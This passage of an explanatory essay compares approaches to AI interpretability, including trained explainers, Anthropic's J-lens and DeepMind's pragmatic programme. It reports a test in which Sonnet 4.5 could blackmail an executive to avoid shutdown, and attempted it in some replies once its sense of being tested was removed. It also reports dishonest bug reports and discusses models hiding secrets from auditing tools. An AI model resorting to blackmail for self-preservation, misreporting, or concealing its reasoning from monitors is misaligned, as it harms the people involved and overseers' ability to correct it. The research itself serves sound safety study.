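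The two sides therefore disagree about which scores to trust. DeepMind wants ambitious work to show results on tasks too. Lindsey, whose position is in between, finds tasks useful for confirming a result but not for finding one. In one project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two asking what a model's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction that seemed to represent it. They tested only afterwards whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind accepts that this approach works for a team with early access to new models and good judgement about which leads to follow. It advises most others to check after about two weeks whether an exploration is productive.

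### Whether trained explainers will keep improving

The argument for end-to-end training is that predictions about a model's behaviour are easy to check, so researchers can produce large amounts of training data. Learned systems have often overtaken hand-designed ones when given enough data and computation. If an assistant can predict a model well only by learning how it works, more training should also improve its understanding of the model.

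The PCD results support this only in part. Huang and colleagues found that the decoder's prediction loss fell steadily throughout training, while the interpretability of its concepts plateaued. Allowing more active concepts or changing the size of the decoder's adapter brought no significant improvement. An assistant may thus keep learning after the part that people can read has stopped improving, which is a particular problem for a method whose results are supposed to be useful to people.

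The last premise is also doubtful, because a copy of the target model can predict the target's behaviour just by doing the same task, as Li and colleagues' explainers probably did.

Critics add that this approach uses one opaque model to explain another. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that, with NLAs, a reader can't trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the verbalizer can describe thoughts that the target model never had.

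The PCD's developers have two replies. The first is that a bottleneck lets people trace an answer to a short list of concepts. The second is that training can reward claims that people can test, or explanations that help a person predict the target model, with another language model standing in for the person. For example, if an explainer claims that the "smile" model will stop hinting at faces when a certain latent is removed, people can test that claim without knowing how the explainer reached it.

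The second reply works for claims whose consequences someone can check today. It doesn't help much with a claim about a motive that would affect behaviour only in some rare future situation. An explainer's good record on ordinary cases is weak evidence for such a claim, unless people also know why the explainer is usually right. Gao's case for understanding is most persuasive for claims of this kind.

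But people may not be able to reach the understanding he wants. A commenter on his essay objects that no human mind could hold all the detail in a large model, and that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter sees little reason to call the aim ambitious if it is only to get more robust answers than other methods provide. Nobody has a complete human explanation of a large model, so the choice at present is between partial ones and opaque explainers.

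### Whether words can carry what an activation contains

Supporters of verbal explainers can point out that SAEs are poorly suited to some information, such as the days of the week, which models represent as a circle. Larger SAEs also keep recovering concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error. A verbal explainer is a language model, so it can process an activation nonlinearly and write a sentence describing how concepts relate. The objection to verbal explainers is that some of what an activation contains may be impossible to put into words.

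In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic's researchers studied which parts of an activation a model can report and whether it also uses those parts to reason.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, improves on the logit lens by estimating what the skipped layers usually do to an activation. For each layer $l$, the team computed

$$J_l = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h^{(\text{final})}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}} ,$$

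which measures how a small change at token $t$ affects the final layer at that token and every later token $t'$. They averaged over 1,000 texts. The lens then gives

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_l h)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm stands for the model's usual rescaling before the output. The result is a ranking of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, either now or later. If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens again.

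So each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The team uses the term "J-space" for the activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The part of an activation in the J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance.

This small part strongly affects what the model reports. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split their vectors for the possible answers into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then used each part to swap one answer for another, with changes of equal size. The new answer appeared among the model's top five in 59 percent of trials when they swapped the inside part and 5 percent when they swapped the outside part. The rate for the outside part fell to zero when they also prevented the new concept from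 re-entering the J-space at later layers.

The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words, so some of their advantage in this test is built in. A test of silent reasoning is more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without writing the word. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. In 90 problems of this kind, the researchers used probes to find the unspoken step and split the probes' directions in the same way. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for the part outside it. The 28 percent fell to 6 percent when the researchers held the relevant J-space directions fixed, so most of that effect also depended on the J-space.

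Other abilities do not depend on the J-space. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width, although a number for the width appeared in the J-lens only when a question required it. Anthropic says the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts.

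The experiments show what the target model can report about itself, but a trained explainer may be able to read more, so they don't establish that 90 percent of an activation can't be put into words. A probe or an oracle could learn to state the width of a line, for example, since it is just a number. NLA explanations also let a reconstructor recover 60 to 80 percent of an activation's variance on several Claude models. That figure comes from a different calculation, and the reconstructor may recover things the text never mentions, but it suggests text can carry far more than the J-space does.

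An explainer that starts as a copy of the target model could still have the target's limits. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. One could split an activation into the parts inside and outside the J-space, scale them to the same length, give each to an oracle separately, and compare its answers. If the oracle could answer only from the part inside the J-space, a fluent explanation would leave out much of what the model does automatically.

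The results do not favour nonlinear methods over linear ones either, because the J-lens is linear. Like any list of concepts, its output does not show how "spider", "legs" and "eight" are related, and no single token represents a concept such as "prompt injection". The researchers regard NLAs and oracles as complementary to the lens because they can express relations but take more computation and sometimes confabulate. Only a small fraction of SAE latents align with the J-space, and the rest mostly concern syntax and other low-level processing.

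An auditor needs to know whether dangerous behaviour would pass through the J-space, the part that is easy to verbalize. In the team's tests, deliberate reasoning usually did. The researchers warn that a misaligned behaviour might become automatic with enough training and then bypass the J-space, as grammar does. Verbal tools would be least reliable for such behaviour, which would be a reason to trace circuits instead.

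### Unprompted output and leading questions

Asking an activation oracle "Is the model hiding something?" gives it the hypothesis. An NLA or the J-lens receives no question, so a mention of concealment in their output seems like stronger evidence. How much stronger depends on how often each tool would produce the same output if the model were hiding nothing.

Suppose the oracle answers "yes" for 90 percent of models that hide something and 60 percent of those that don't. A "yes" is then only 1.5 times as likely when the model is hiding something. Suppose an NLA mentions concealment for 20 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second. A mention is then 20 times as likely when the model is hiding something, so it is much stronger evidence than the oracle's "yes".

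When the tools find nothing, however, the oracle gives the stronger evidence. With these invented numbers, it answers "no" for 10 percent of the models that hide something and 40 percent of the others, so a "no" is fair evidence that nothing is hidden. The NLA fails to mention concealment for 80 percent of the models that hide something and 99 percent of the others, so the omission is very weak evidence. Direct questions can therefore be better for ruling something out, if the investigator has measured how the oracle answers in cases where the correct answer is known.

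Another reason to avoid leading questions when talking to the target model is that a question can put the concept an investigator is looking for into the activations. In the July 2026 experiments, Anthropic's researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after different questions. When the model only had to predict the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens. When the question asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. Telling a model to ignore a concept also made the concept more likely to appear than not mentioning it. An oracle that reads saved activations avoids this problem because its question comes after the target model has finished.

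Unprompted output can also mislead, because there is so much of it. A transcript of 500 tokens read at 25 layers gives 12,500 ranked lists of words. If "fake" reached the top of one list in a thousand by chance, it would appear about a dozen times. An investigator who already suspects that the model has recognised a test will notice these and pass over the rest, so the investigator's expectations bias the result much as a leading question to the tool would. An NLA is also biased towards describing activations as thoughts, because its warm start taught it to do so.

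Investigators can reduce this problem by choosing the words before they look, counting them in comparable harmless transcripts, and then intervening. The Anthropic team intervened in the scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" had appeared in the J-lens while the model read the prompt, and the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. The share of replies in which the model said it was being tested then fell from 71 percent to 3 percent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 replies, up from none.

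This is much better evidence than the list of words alone, because it shows that these directions affect the model's behaviour. However, the team had chosen the words from readouts on the same six prompts. The experiment shares a weakness with the earlier steering experiment, since removing "fake" and "fictional" could have effects besides removing suspicion. In most of the altered replies, the model still refused to blackmail anyone and gave ethical reasons.

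### Where the positions make different predictions

Experiments could settle some of the dispute. If the end-to-end view is right, explainers trained with much more data should outperform prompting and probes on audits that they weren't trained for. DeepMind's experience suggests that simple methods will remain hard to beat. So far, the audits support DeepMind, since black-box tools usually did at least as well as the trained explainers. But those explainers were small and early, and nobody has tested how their audit results change over a large range of training compute.

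Researchers also disagree about whether studying small models helps explain larger ones. Gao thinks a fully interpretable GPT-1 would reveal recurring patterns that make GPT-2 easier to interpret, and so on to larger models. Google DeepMind leaves GPT-2 small and toy models off its list of promising settings because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models. Researchers could test Gao's view by measuring whether circuits found in one model reduce the work needed to explain the next larger one.

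The positions also imply different predictions about what happens when developers train a model against an interpretability tool. A supporter of ambitious work, commenting on Gao's essay, argues that optimising against any such tool encourages the model to hide what the tool detects. Deeper understanding might be more robust, and might let developers correct the cause of a problem instead of training against the tool's output. In an experiment, researchers could penalise a model organism whenever a particular tool detects its secret, then check which other tools still find it.

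Anthropic's researchers have shown that training can change what the J-lens detects, though for a different purpose. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task. In tasks without interruptions, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then appeared more often in the J-lens, and a score for dishonest reports about invented software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for these words raised the score to 0.22. The experiment did not look for cases where training produces the words without the honesty, which would be the worrying result for monitoring.

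Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives within two to five. Someone who expects to have several decades could reasonably choose the slower programme from the same evidence. One commenter on DeepMind's post objects that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be used, and that planning for impact steers people away from such work. DeepMind concedes that this might be true and wants some researchers to continue with basic science, but argues that the field already has so much of it that the next researcher should do something else.

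They also differ on who needs to understand the model, and how fully. Gao wants people to understand it, and accepts that this may be impossible. The PCD's developers are content for an assistant to understand the model fully, as long as people can question the assistant and check its claims. DeepMind considers partial understanding enough when it solves the problem at hand. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field's goal is probably dead. Gao could agree that the odds are poor and still pursue that goal, because he defends it as a bet with a very large payoff.
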